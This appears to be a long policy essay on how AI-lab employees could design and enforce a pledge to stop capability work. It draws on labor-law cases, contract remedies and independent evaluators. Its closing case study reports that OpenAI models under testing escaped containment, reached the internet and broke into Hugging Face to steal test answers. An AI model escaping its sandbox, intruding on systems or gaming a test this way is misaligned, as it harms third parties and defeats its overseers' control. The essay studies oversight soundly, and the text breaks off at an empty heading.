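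A pledge could copy the trial judge's temporary order. If the lab agreed to switch off the disputed model until the panel ruled, signers could keep working and nobody would lose pay.

The miners' contract also provided for a safety committee. If the committee found an immediate danger and recommended an evacuation, the company had to clear the area. The company's only recourse was to seek the removal of committee members who acted arbitrarily. The committee inspected the mine after the collapse, but nobody showed that it had found an immediate danger. The appeals court apparently thought the miners' own vote was as good as a committee finding. The Supreme Court doubted this, because bypassing the committee also bypassed the threat of removal, which was the only deterrent to an unreasonable decision. Signers could make the same mistake if they appointed a panel and then voted in a group chat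 to stop work before the panel had ruled.

### Slow harm from uranium dust

The TNS company made armor-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium in Jonesboro, Tennessee. Depleted uranium dust is mildly radioactive and toxic to the kidneys, but it may take years to make anyone ill. Of these cases, the TNS dispute is the most similar to one over AI risk, because the harm from AI is also uncertain and may be delayed.

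State inspectors visited the plant eight times between September 1979 and May 1981 and found problems every time. Some workers wanted to strike in the autumn of 1980, but the union advised against it because of the no-strike clause. In March 1981 the union announced that its members would stop work when the contract expired at the end of April and stay out until TNS fixed the safety problems. They walked out on 1 May. TNS hired permanent replacements and refused to take the workers back when they offered to return in February 1982.

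The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the main labor law. Ten years later, three of the four board members who heard the case voted against the workers. Two thought the evidence of danger was too weak, and the third thought safety had not been the only cause of the walkout. An appeals court sent the case back because neither reason had majority support.

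In the NLRB's *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999), two of three members ruled for the workers. They adopted a test for slow-acting dangers with four requirements:

1. The employees believed in good faith that their working conditions were abnormally dangerous.
2. This belief helped cause the stoppage, even if the employees also wanted something else, such as higher pay.
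3. Ascertainable, objective evidence supported the belief.
4. The danger posed an immediate threat to health or safety.

The NLRB's prosecutor has to show that each requirement was more likely than not met, but doesn't have to prove that the workplace was dangerous. The NLRB also read "immediate" loosely. For slow-acting dangers, a reasonable possibility of serious future illness is enough if that possibility already exists when people stop work.

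The test therefore combines an ordinary standard of proof with a lower threshold for the risk. The "one in ten chance" wording suggested earlier for a pledge would work the same way, and requiring objective evidence would keep signers from acting on a rumor.

The workers' victory lasted less than three years. In the Sixth Circuit's *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted the four-part test but found that the evidence did not meet the third requirement. It went through the four facts on which the NLRB had relied:

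| Evidence of danger | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Uranium dust exceeded the permitted concentration at 11 workstations | True of some workstations, but says little about harm to the workers |
| Many employees had to wear respirators for long periods | The respirators were a response to the danger |
| Radiation doses were above those typical of the nuclear industry | They were within the legal limit of 5 rems a year |
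| Urine samples contained high levels of uranium | They were within the Army standard that Tennessee used |

The last answer is debatable, since 19.5% of the workers had given at least one sample above the "action" level in that standard. But the court pointed out that regulators set such limits with a wide safety margin. It also gave weight to the inspectors' decision not to use their power to close the plant. It accepted that inaction doesn't prove a workplace is safe, because a regulator can be slow or badly informed.

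The court also objected to the NLRB's delays, which had let the potential back pay grow for years. It canceled the NLRB's ruling in July 2002, 21 years after the walkout, and the workers lost the back pay and reinstatement they had won.

The four-part test is less secure now. The Sixth Circuit accepted it because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, so a court today would interpret section 502 for itself and might require proof that the danger was real.

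Signers would have neither an inspector's citations nor an official standard like the 5-rem limit. The nearest substitute is the lab's own safety policy, which at least shows what the lab considered too risky. The lab could point to an outside evaluator that had tested the model and raised no objection, and signers would then have to explain what the evaluator had missed.

### A cold machine shop and a broken screen

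Workers who have not promised to avoid strikes may not need to prove any danger. On 5 January 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit (−12°C), and the furnace that heated the Washington Aluminum Company's machine shop had broken down overnight. Soon after their shift began, seven non-union machinists went home without making a specific demand. The company's president ordered their dismissal that morning.

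The machinists relied on section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". All seven Supreme Court justices who took part in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962) ruled for them. The company was already repairing the furnace, so the walkout may have been unnecessary, but the Court held that the walkout's reasonableness was "irrelevant" to whether there was a labor dispute. Section 7 does not protect stoppages that are unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, so workers with a no-strike clause usually still need section 502.

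A single employee can sometimes refuse a dangerous task under a separate safety rule. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to clear fallen parts from a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 one worker fell through the screen and died. Two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the safety director, and Deemer called the federal safety agency. The next night a foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and gave them written reprimands.

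In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule the two men relied on. It protects an employee from punishment for refusing to work if a reasonable person in the same position would see a real danger of death or serious injury, and there is too little time for the regulator to deal with it. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to fix the problem first. The rule doesn't entitle employees to pay for the hours they refuse to work.

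| Protection | What workers must show about the danger | What the employer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7 (*Washington Aluminum*) | Nothing, but the dispute must be about their employment | Dismiss them for stopping work together |
| Section 502 (*Gateway Coal*, *TNS*) | An honest belief supported by objective evidence | Enforce a no-strike promise or, according to the NLRB, replace them permanently |
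| Safety rule (*Whirlpool*) | A reasonable person would fear death or serious injury, with no time for other remedies | Punish the refusal |

### Would these rules protect AI lab employees?

Signers in the United States would naturally start with section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* notes that the Act gives most private-sector workers, unionized or not, the right to strike. Duff's *Labor Viscerality?* applied this right to people who stopped work because they feared Covid, and concluded that non-union employees who act together in good faith over a danger have a strong initial claim to protection from dismissal. No known commentary applies section 502 to AI lab staff.

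The act excludes supervisors, which roughly means people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct other employees. A research lead who assigns work to five engineers might have no protection. A researcher who directs only AI agents probably isn't a supervisor, because the agents aren't employees.

Some signers may also work for a company that the NLRB does not cover. OnLabor (2026) reported in February that the agency dropped its charges against SpaceX after concluding that it lacked jurisdiction. SpaceX now includes the AI lab xAI, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, so the same conclusion could leave xAI's staff without the agency's help, though that is not settled.

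American labor law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and collect their pay but refuse some of their duties, so a signer who came in and did only safety research could be easier to dismiss than one who stayed at home. Lovely describes a plan by Google DeepMind's staff in Britain for "research strikes", in which they would hold back major improvements to products such as Gemini but keep making small ones to avoid detection. American law doesn't apply to those staff, but signers in California who copied the plan would risk losing legal protection.

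Even when section 7 protects a full walkout, an employer that can't dismiss the strikers may still be able to replace them permanently. An AI lab might not need to hire replacements, since its own models could take over part of the work. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* argues that replacing strikers with technology should be unlawful in some circumstances. A union contract could give more protection than the law does. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* lists terms that unions already negotiate, including dismissal only for just cause and stock that keeps vesting during a strike.

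The greatest obstacle is that all three protections concern the workers' own employment. Section 502 would apply well to technicians whose lab ordered them to work beside a robot that had already injured a colleague. But a model that could help a stranger build a weapon is no more dangerous to the engineers who trained it than to other people. Section 502 also covers only conditions at the employee's own workplace. If one lab in the invented pledge broke its policy, signers at the other two could hardly claim that their own offices had become dangerous.

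In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too*, Andrias (2026), a labor law professor, argues that workers must have a say in what they build and whom it serves. This is a case for giving workers more power, and existing law may not protect a stoppage for that purpose. Workers could bring a stoppage closer to what the law protects by making their objection part of the job's terms. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain are trying this by seeking a right to refuse projects, along with an independent ethics body (Fortune, 2026). If American signers demanded a similar right from their employer, a stoppage over it would look more like a dispute about conditions of employment.

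The wording of the first notice could therefore decide whether signers keep their jobs. The law may not protect them if they write, "We are stopping because this model threatens the public." "We are stopping because managers ordered us to run this model without the required monitoring and disciplined two people who refused" is at least partly about how the lab treats its employees. The stated reason has to be genuine, since the lab will probably call it a pretext. When TNS argued that its workers really wanted more money, the workers could point to the written warning their union had sent seven weeks before the walkout and to the monthly safety reports that had hung above the time clock.

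Signers would need the same kind of record, dated, and everyone who stops work should have seen it beforehand. The NLRB judges conditions as they appeared to the workers at the time, though it may also consider later evidence that confirms their fears. A test report that leaks a week after the walkout could help show that the danger was real, but it can't show why anyone walked out.

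## What commercial parties have that pledging employees lack

Labor law may protect signers from their employer, but it doesn't make them keep their promises to each other. Suppose the panel rules that the invented pledge's trigger has occurred, and 300 of the 500 signers stop capability work while the other 200 continue. A company whose partners broke their promises this way would turn to its lawyers. The 300 could also sue, but they would probably lose, and they would gain little even if they won.

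### Can signers sue each other?

A contract requires an exchange, and each side can give a promise, so "I will stop if you will" is enough in principle. The May 2026 proposal comes close to that form because each promise depends on the others. People who separately sign a public statement have exchanged nothing, and a signer who can withdraw whenever she likes hasn't really promised anything.

It is less clear whether a reasonable reader would take the pledge as a legal commitment or only a moral one. American courts can enforce a deal even if the parties never thought about its legal consequences, but they generally respect a clear statement that a promise isn't legally binding. English courts presume that business partners mean to be bound and that friends don't, but 500 colleagues with a shared worry don't fit either presumption. No court is known to have ruled on a pledge like this, so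 drafters should state whether they intend it to be legally binding.

If the 300 won, they would want an order keeping the others away from capability work. Judges are reluctant to control whether people work. They don't order anyone to do a job, partly because nobody can supervise a resentful researcher and partly because the US Constitution bans forced labor. In Britain, a 1992 statute rules out such orders. The judge in *Gateway Coal* ordered an end to a strike, but any miner could still have resigned. These limits protect signers from a lab that wants to force them back to work.

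Courts sometimes enforce a promise to stay away from work. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge could not make the soprano Johanna Wagner sing at the theater that had hired her, but he stopped her from singing at a rival one. But Wagner had made that promise to a manager who was going to pay her, and signers don't pay each other. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also has a statute that voids most contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession. A signer who wanted to keep working could argue that the statute covers a 60-day stoppage.

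Money is the usual remedy for a broken contract. A court tries to put the victims where they would have been if everyone had kept the promise. In the earlier example, the 300 who stopped work lost $30,000 each in wages, but they would have lost the same amount if all 500 had stopped, so the breach didn't cause that loss. The breach did reduce their chance of changing the lab's behavior, but no judge could assign a dollar value to that.

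Signers could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, but American courts won't enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. A deposit is more practical. Each signer could pay $5,000 to a trustee when the pledge opens, and the trustee would return it to everyone who complied. The deposit alone is too small, since a signer who kept working would lose $5,000 but keep $30,000 in wages. It would be enough if, once an adjudicator confirmed the event, the wage fund described earlier repaid the $30,000 to signers who had stopped working, because then only those who carried on would lose money.

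A lab could pay signers to stay. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who left that year, describes a case in which several senior people tell the chief executive that they will quit over a deal. The chief executive can offer the most senior a $15 million bonus to stay, and if a few accept, the others lose confidence and stay too. A signer who took the bonus would probably owe nothing, whereas a supplier that broke a contract to take such an offer from a customer's rival would owe the customer damages.

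A bank that thinks a Determinations Committee ruled wrongly pays anyway, since a court would make it. Without that threat, signers would follow a ruling mainly because it convinced them, or because they would be ashamed to ignore it in front of colleagues. A signer who thinks the panel was wrong can stay in her job, and colleagues who share her doubts won't think less of her. Shame also works only if people can see who complied. Resignations are visible, but nobody outside a team can easily check whether a colleague has switched to safety research.

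### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

An earlier promise by AI researchers was backed only by their reputations. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill people without a human decision. Signers promised neither to take part in nor to "support" making, trading or using such weapons. According to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), 150 companies, including Google DeepMind, and more than 2,400 individuals signed. Adams's *Giant Tech Foes Unite Against AI Weapons* names Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis among the individuals.

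In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune reported. The contract reportedly says the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, described the deal as not allowing the Pentagon to use the models to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner considers the "should not" wording unenforceable.

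He argues that signers who stayed at Google were breaking the pledge. Google was supplying its best AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons, had given up the power to restrict how that military used it, and relied on the signers to keep improving it, which looks to him like support. He anticipates the defense that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He sees three honest options for a signer: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say why the pledge no longer applies to them, or quit.

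Neither Dean nor Hassabis is known to have answered Turner directly. The closest thing to a reply is an interview Turner quotes, in which Hassabis defended working with governments in a more dangerous world. Hassabis said that Google's principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He also points out that Google removed an explicit ban on weapons work from its principles in 2025.

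Hassabis argues more generally against such devices. Turner quotes him from a book about DeepMind as saying that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that anyone who fixes bright lines years ahead will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He preferred to earn trust inside Google and take part in decisions as they came up. Turner replies that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with stock and friendships at stake. The 2018 pledge partly supports Hassabis, because its drafters wrote about weapons and the dispute was over a general-purpose model. A panel with the power to interpret the pledge's wording could have dealt with that, but the signers didn't have one.

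The 2018 pledge didn't say what a signer had to do if an employer crossed the line, or by when. Turner first thought that Dean was breaking the pledge. In August 2026, about three months after the deal, Dean left Google to start a company. Turner then added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honored his pledge, though he also wrote that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon. Others could reasonably disagree with both judgments.

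A panel could have decided from the pledge and the reported contract whether the word "support" covers building a general model that an employer sells to an army without binding limits. But no panel could have determined whether the Pentagon has put Gemini into a weapon, and Turner doubts that Google itself would know.

Existing organizations may not step in. Turner had asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to back Anthropic, which was resisting similar Pentagon demands. The association's leaders told a conference in February that they planned to poll the members, but by Turner's account the poll never took place. The reasons he heard included a lack of time and uncertainty about which principle to cite. A pledge panel would need a duty to answer by a deadline.

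Turner's three options would also make a good rule. After a ruling that the trigger has occurred, each signer could have a week to stop work, publish a reason for not stopping, or publicly withdraw from the pledge. Signers then couldn't keep the credit for signing while quietly ignoring the ruling.

### Someone to argue that nothing happened

Every commercial dispute described so far had two sides that stood to gain from opposite answers. Sellers of protection looked for weaknesses in the buyers' case, and Akorn's lawyers did the same with Fresenius's. Signers may disagree among themselves, but none of them has the job of defending the lab, and the lab never agreed to let a panel judge it. The panel could easily treat a confident allegation as proven because nobody argued against it.

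Courts sometimes face this problem too. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), both the company and the government told the US Supreme Court that the limits on firing the agency's director were unconstitutional, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the limits. He lost, but four of the nine justices agreed with him that the limits were constitutional.

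A pledge could name such an advocate on the day it opens. The advocate should see everything the panel sees, be able to question witnesses, and publish their argument alongside the ruling. Like the outside panel members, the advocate should get a fixed fee. Someone who has worked on safety at a lab would be a good choice, because the strongest objections will often be technical. For example, the advocate might argue that the missing monitoring duplicated another system, or that the model had no access to anything it could damage.

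An appointed advocate still lacks information that only the lab has. If the monitoring was running on a different server, the lab could end the case with one email, but an outsider might never think of that possibility. The panel should therefore send the lab the allegation and invite it to answer within a few days, without asking it to accept the panel's authority.

Many labs would say nothing. Their lawyers will worry that a regulator or a plaintiff could use the answer against them, and managers may not want to treat the panel as legitimate. How much the panel should read into silence depends on how likely an innocent lab would be to reply. Suppose the panel starts with a 30% probability that the monitoring was off, and a lab that had left it off would always stay silent. If a lab with nothing to hide would send its records 80% of the time, the probability after silence is

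0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%.

If an innocent lab would reply only 10% of the time, the result is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32%, barely above the 30% the panel started with. So the panel should make replying as easy as possible, for instance by letting the lab show the records to an outside evaluator who reports only whether the monitoring was on.

The pledge should also fix in advance how the panel will treat silence. In *Robust Rules for Voluntary Disclosure*, Auster and Mass (2026) model a decision-maker who wants the best guaranteed result when she can't put probabilities on everything. Earlier theory had found that committing to a rule beforehand doesn't help her in many such situations, but they find that it does under this kind of uncertainty. Without a fixed rule, she will be tempted to go easy on a silent party if she is unsure about the underlying facts, and to be too harsh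 if she is unsure whether that party has the evidence. In the second case, a fixed rule helps both sides. A pledge panel could be unsure about both, so it is hard to predict which way it would err, but a rule written before anyone is under suspicion protects against either mistake.

If the three labs went further and agreed on the panel together, the process would have a real opposing side, but the agreement might also create an antitrust problem, since the labs compete. An article in Lawfare explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to each other. A lab that decides for itself under public pressure raises little concern, because the main antitrust rule applies to agreements. Answering a panel's letter would therefore be safe, but a joint promise by three competitors to stop work whenever the panel says so might not be.

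### Evidence that belongs to the lab

In the Akorn case, the court could compel both companies to hand over documents. A lab has no duty to give documents to its employees' panel. Signers may know a lot, but their employment contracts and trade secret law usually forbid them to share internal records with outsiders, and sharing them with a panel of outsiders and staff from rival labs would be especially serious. If the panel relied only on public information, as the swap committees do, it could miss anything a lab kept secret.

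Whistleblower laws help less than signers might hope. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A lab that breaches its own policy, the subject of the invented pledge, can therefore also break the law. The act forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company about such a breach or a serious danger to the public. But this protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An older California law protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government.

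The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. None of these laws lists a private pledge panel as a permitted recipient. A signer could safely take a document to her own lawyer and then to the attorney general, but if the lawyer passed it to the panel so the panel could decide whether 500 people should stop work, the immunity probably wouldn't apply. The panel would have to wait for the state to publish something, which could take months or never happen.

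Published reports are safer to use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also obtained non-public information, which it could publish only after the companies cleared it. Signers could quote the report to the panel without breaking any promise to their employer. But a report covering February to March can't show whether a safeguard was missing in the autumn.

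Evaluators based inside a lab could fill that gap. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, and the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

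The first results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been removed and to describe it in general terms. A pledge panel would therefore get an expert's answer with few of the reasons for it. That might be enough for signers who trust METR, and it is far more than they could find out alone about a lab where they don't work.

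OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. If a report were delayed by even two weeks, signers on the ten-day stoppage described earlier would have to decide whether to go back before it came out. OpenAI says it has also let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, with each team using its own methods to assess a particular ability. Such tests can help show that a model has reached a high risk level, but they can't show whether engineers switched off its monitoring on a particular day.

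Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The second point is more serious for a pledge, because a lab could end access just when the panel needed an answer. Drafters could treat an unexplained withdrawal of access as a refusal to reply under the rule on silence.

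Evaluators also choose their own questions, within the limits they agree with the lab. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a pledge required proof on the balance of probabilities, the panel would have to guess whether "plausible" meant 20% or 60%. The panel should send evaluators its exact question early and ask for a probability, though the evaluators could answer only if both they and the lab agreed to it.

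### Irving's objection

Even with an advocate and an evaluator, the panel will often have to rule on mixed evidence. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this is a weakness of conditional commitments in general. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to Scott Alexander's argument against stopping unilaterally, Irving denies that companies would always find a conditional pause easier to accept than a simple one. To keep a conditional promise, he argues, a company has to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", such as signs of what its rivals will do, which companies tend not to do. He would rather have one lab stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows.

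Irving is writing about companies, and part of his objection is weaker for employees. A company has to persuade managers, directors and investors before it gives up revenue, but an employee can decide alone over a weekend. People do leave jobs on incomplete evidence, as Turner did when he quit without knowing how the Pentagon would use Gemini. The strategic part can also be simpler. Signers can check a tally to see how many colleagues have joined, while a lab has to interpret its rivals' statements and guess at their hidden work to judge whether they have really paused.

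Employees also lack a single decision-maker. When the evidence is ambiguous, a chief executive can decide for the whole company, but 500 signers would each decide for themselves. Suppose each wants to be at least 50% sure that the event occurred before stopping, and their estimates are spread evenly from 30% to 80%. Then 300 stop and 200 carry on, as in the example at the start, although all of them are sincere. If a trusted panel rules that the event occurred, and this raises everyone's estimate by 15 percentage points, 450 stop. If signers have little faith in the panel and their estimates rise by only 5 points, 350 stop.

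An adjudicator therefore answers Irving's objection only as far as signers trust it. Signers no longer have to interpret test logs and redacted reports themselves, but they have to decide in advance whose interpretation to accept. An unconditional decision avoids this. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), *Against SURA* attacked the advice that individual employees should quit a reckless lab at once and tell the media and governments why. Someone who follows that advice has to judge the evidence only once and doesn't need anyone else to agree.

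Irving's preferred plan also has an employee version, in which signers could stop work for two weeks on a fixed date and go back if no lab changed anything. They wouldn't need to prove an event before starting, but someone would still have to judge whether a lab's response was good enough to count. A mistake about that would do less harm than a mistake about a trigger event, because the signers would return to work by default and could stop again later. But they would have given up two weeks' pay when, for all they knew, nothing was wrong.

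## One disputed AI event run through each design

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 produced the kind of ambiguous evidence that Irving warned about. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

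Several outside experts thought this incident, mentioned at the start, may have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. Signers of the invented pledge would have had to decide whether to stop work.

### What "critical" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two risk levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Flaw-finding: without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
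- Attack: it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

When a model is Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends a rating. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Test scores inform the rating but don't settle it, because the group also uses "holistic judgment".

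Four days after the disclosure, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported the experts' arguments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the model had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, on a plain reading, because the model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wanted OpenAI to carry the burden of proof. He said that if this wasn't Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked.

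Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree, since "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than the ones the models had used. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, had already said that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high".

But Johnston's doubt applies only to the flaw-finding condition. Under the attack condition, a panel would argue about "novel" and "hardened". OpenAI's statement supports the yes side on "novel", because it describes the models finding "novel attack paths in real-world systems". On "hardened", the yes side could point out that the policy lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the systems whose hacking could lead to catastrophe, and that the models broke into part of that infrastructure. The no side could reply that the policy rates a single model, while in July many copies of more than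 one model pooled their work.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish the results. The later announcements came closer to an answer:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
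| 28 July | OpenAI has deactivated the research model and will take the case to its Safety Advisory Group after the review |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and plans to change its policy |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, publish their own |
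| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating |

OpenAI is not known to have published a rating for the research model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) implies that the research model was never designated Critical, since Astra was the first model to be. That could mean the Safety Advisory Group rated it below the Critical threshold, or that nobody finished rating a model that was already out of use.

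The training pause doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said it lacked the protections against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's policy requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these protections were required only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. In the policy's table, that phrase appears in the column describing the risk, but not in the adjacent column listing the required safeguards. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the two columns should be read together, as OpenAI read them, or separately, as the critics did.

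### The pledge under four designs

Suppose the invented pledge had opened on 1 July 2026 with OpenAI as one of its three labs, and its drafters had defined "uses" to include internal tests. There would be little dispute over the words "without the safeguards its policy requires". If the research model was Critical, OpenAI should have halted its development, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was running the model without the monitoring it used elsewhere. The dispute would be over whether the model was Critical.

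No panel existed to decide that, so the timetables and outcomes below are the author's inferences from the commercial cases.

A standing committee modeled on the swap market could have opened the case on Wednesday 22 July, once a signer had submitted the question and a member had agreed to take it up. OpenAI's statement and the press reports would easily have met a public information rule. The vote would have been due by Monday 27 July, before OpenAI had published any rating or its full report. Because the evidence was so thin, probably neither answer would have reached 80% of the vote, and the question would have gone to three outside reviewers, who would have had until about the middle of August. They would have had to pick the better answer using only what was public on 27 July. The known facts fit the attack condition fairly well, so a narrow yes seems slightly more likely than a no.

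A judge applying a test like the one for a material adverse effect (MAE) would instead have asked whether the breach had done serious and lasting harm or would reasonably be expected to, and would probably have said no. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and warns that the same behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The policy exists to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the July incident fell far short of that. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model and called in outside investigators, much as Channel Medsystems repaired its falsified records and kept its merger.

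A court's answer would come late. In Akorn, the trial court ruled 162 days after the termination. A ruling that took as long after OpenAI's disclosure would come on 30 December 2026, and an appeal as quick as Akorn's would end in March 2027.

The wording of the pledge matters as much here as who judges it. An earlier suggestion for the pledge would count any breach lasting more than a week. The models regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. Those eleven days would have been long enough to trigger that version of the pledge, provided that the model was Critical.

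Signers who could declare that the trigger had occurred and prove it later would have acted soonest. If 20 of them had supported a notice on 22 July, all 500 could have stopped work the next day. Finding 20 would probably have been easy. Nolan reports that more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, signed a statement published on 28 July (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). But the statement only asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, and Wildeford said that the people he had talked to who signed it didn't want a pause.

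The panel would have had to rule by 1 August, when the ten-day stoppage would have ended. The signers would have had the burden of proof, and OpenAI's review was still weeks from completion, so the panel would probably not have confirmed the trigger. At the wages assumed earlier, the stoppage would have cost signers about $2.5 million in total. Without the ten-day limit, a review as slow as Shell's arbitration against Venture Global would have lasted until late 2028.

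In principle, a signer inside OpenAI could have raised the alarm well before the disclosure. About eight weeks earlier, in late May, one of the company's teams noticed models gaining internet access they weren't allowed, though the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and its recommended rating, with limits for highly sensitive information. A signer might have learned the rating through such a request but would have had no safe way to pass it to a panel.

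An expert panel would have had the best evidence if OpenAI had cooperated. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation four weeks after OpenAI announced it, although they studied why the models misbehaved and did not set out to rate them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks and about 15 employee interviews. Counting from 22 July, these examples suggest the panel would have answered between 19 August and 7 October. OpenAI had encrypted the model and locked it away, so the experts would have needed its permission to run the model, or would have had to work from the logs. They would most likely have found that the model probably met the attack condition, and given a probability.

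If the experts could only verify a lab's own declaration, as in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, they would have had nothing to verify until 1 September, and would then have decided a question about Astra.

| Design | Who could start | Public evidence at the ruling | Time of ruling | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Any signer, with one member's support | OpenAI's first statement and press reports | Vote by 27 July, review by mid-August | No 80% majority, then a narrow yes |
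| Ruling under an MAE-style test | Signers, by notice | Everything published by the time of the hearing | 30 December, or March 2027 after an appeal | No |
| Declaration by signers | Twenty signers | First statement and the updates of 28 and 29 July | Work stops on 23 July, panel rules by 1 August | Ten-day stoppage, then no confirmation |
| Expert panel | Any signer, if the pledge allows it | Less important, since experts would use internal logs | 19 August to 7 October | Probably yes, with a stated probability |

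The designs would have led to different outcomes on nearly the same facts, mostly because they differ in what has to be decided and in who loses if the evidence is insufficient. Uncertainty about the model's real abilities accounts for less of the difference.

### Astra as a second case

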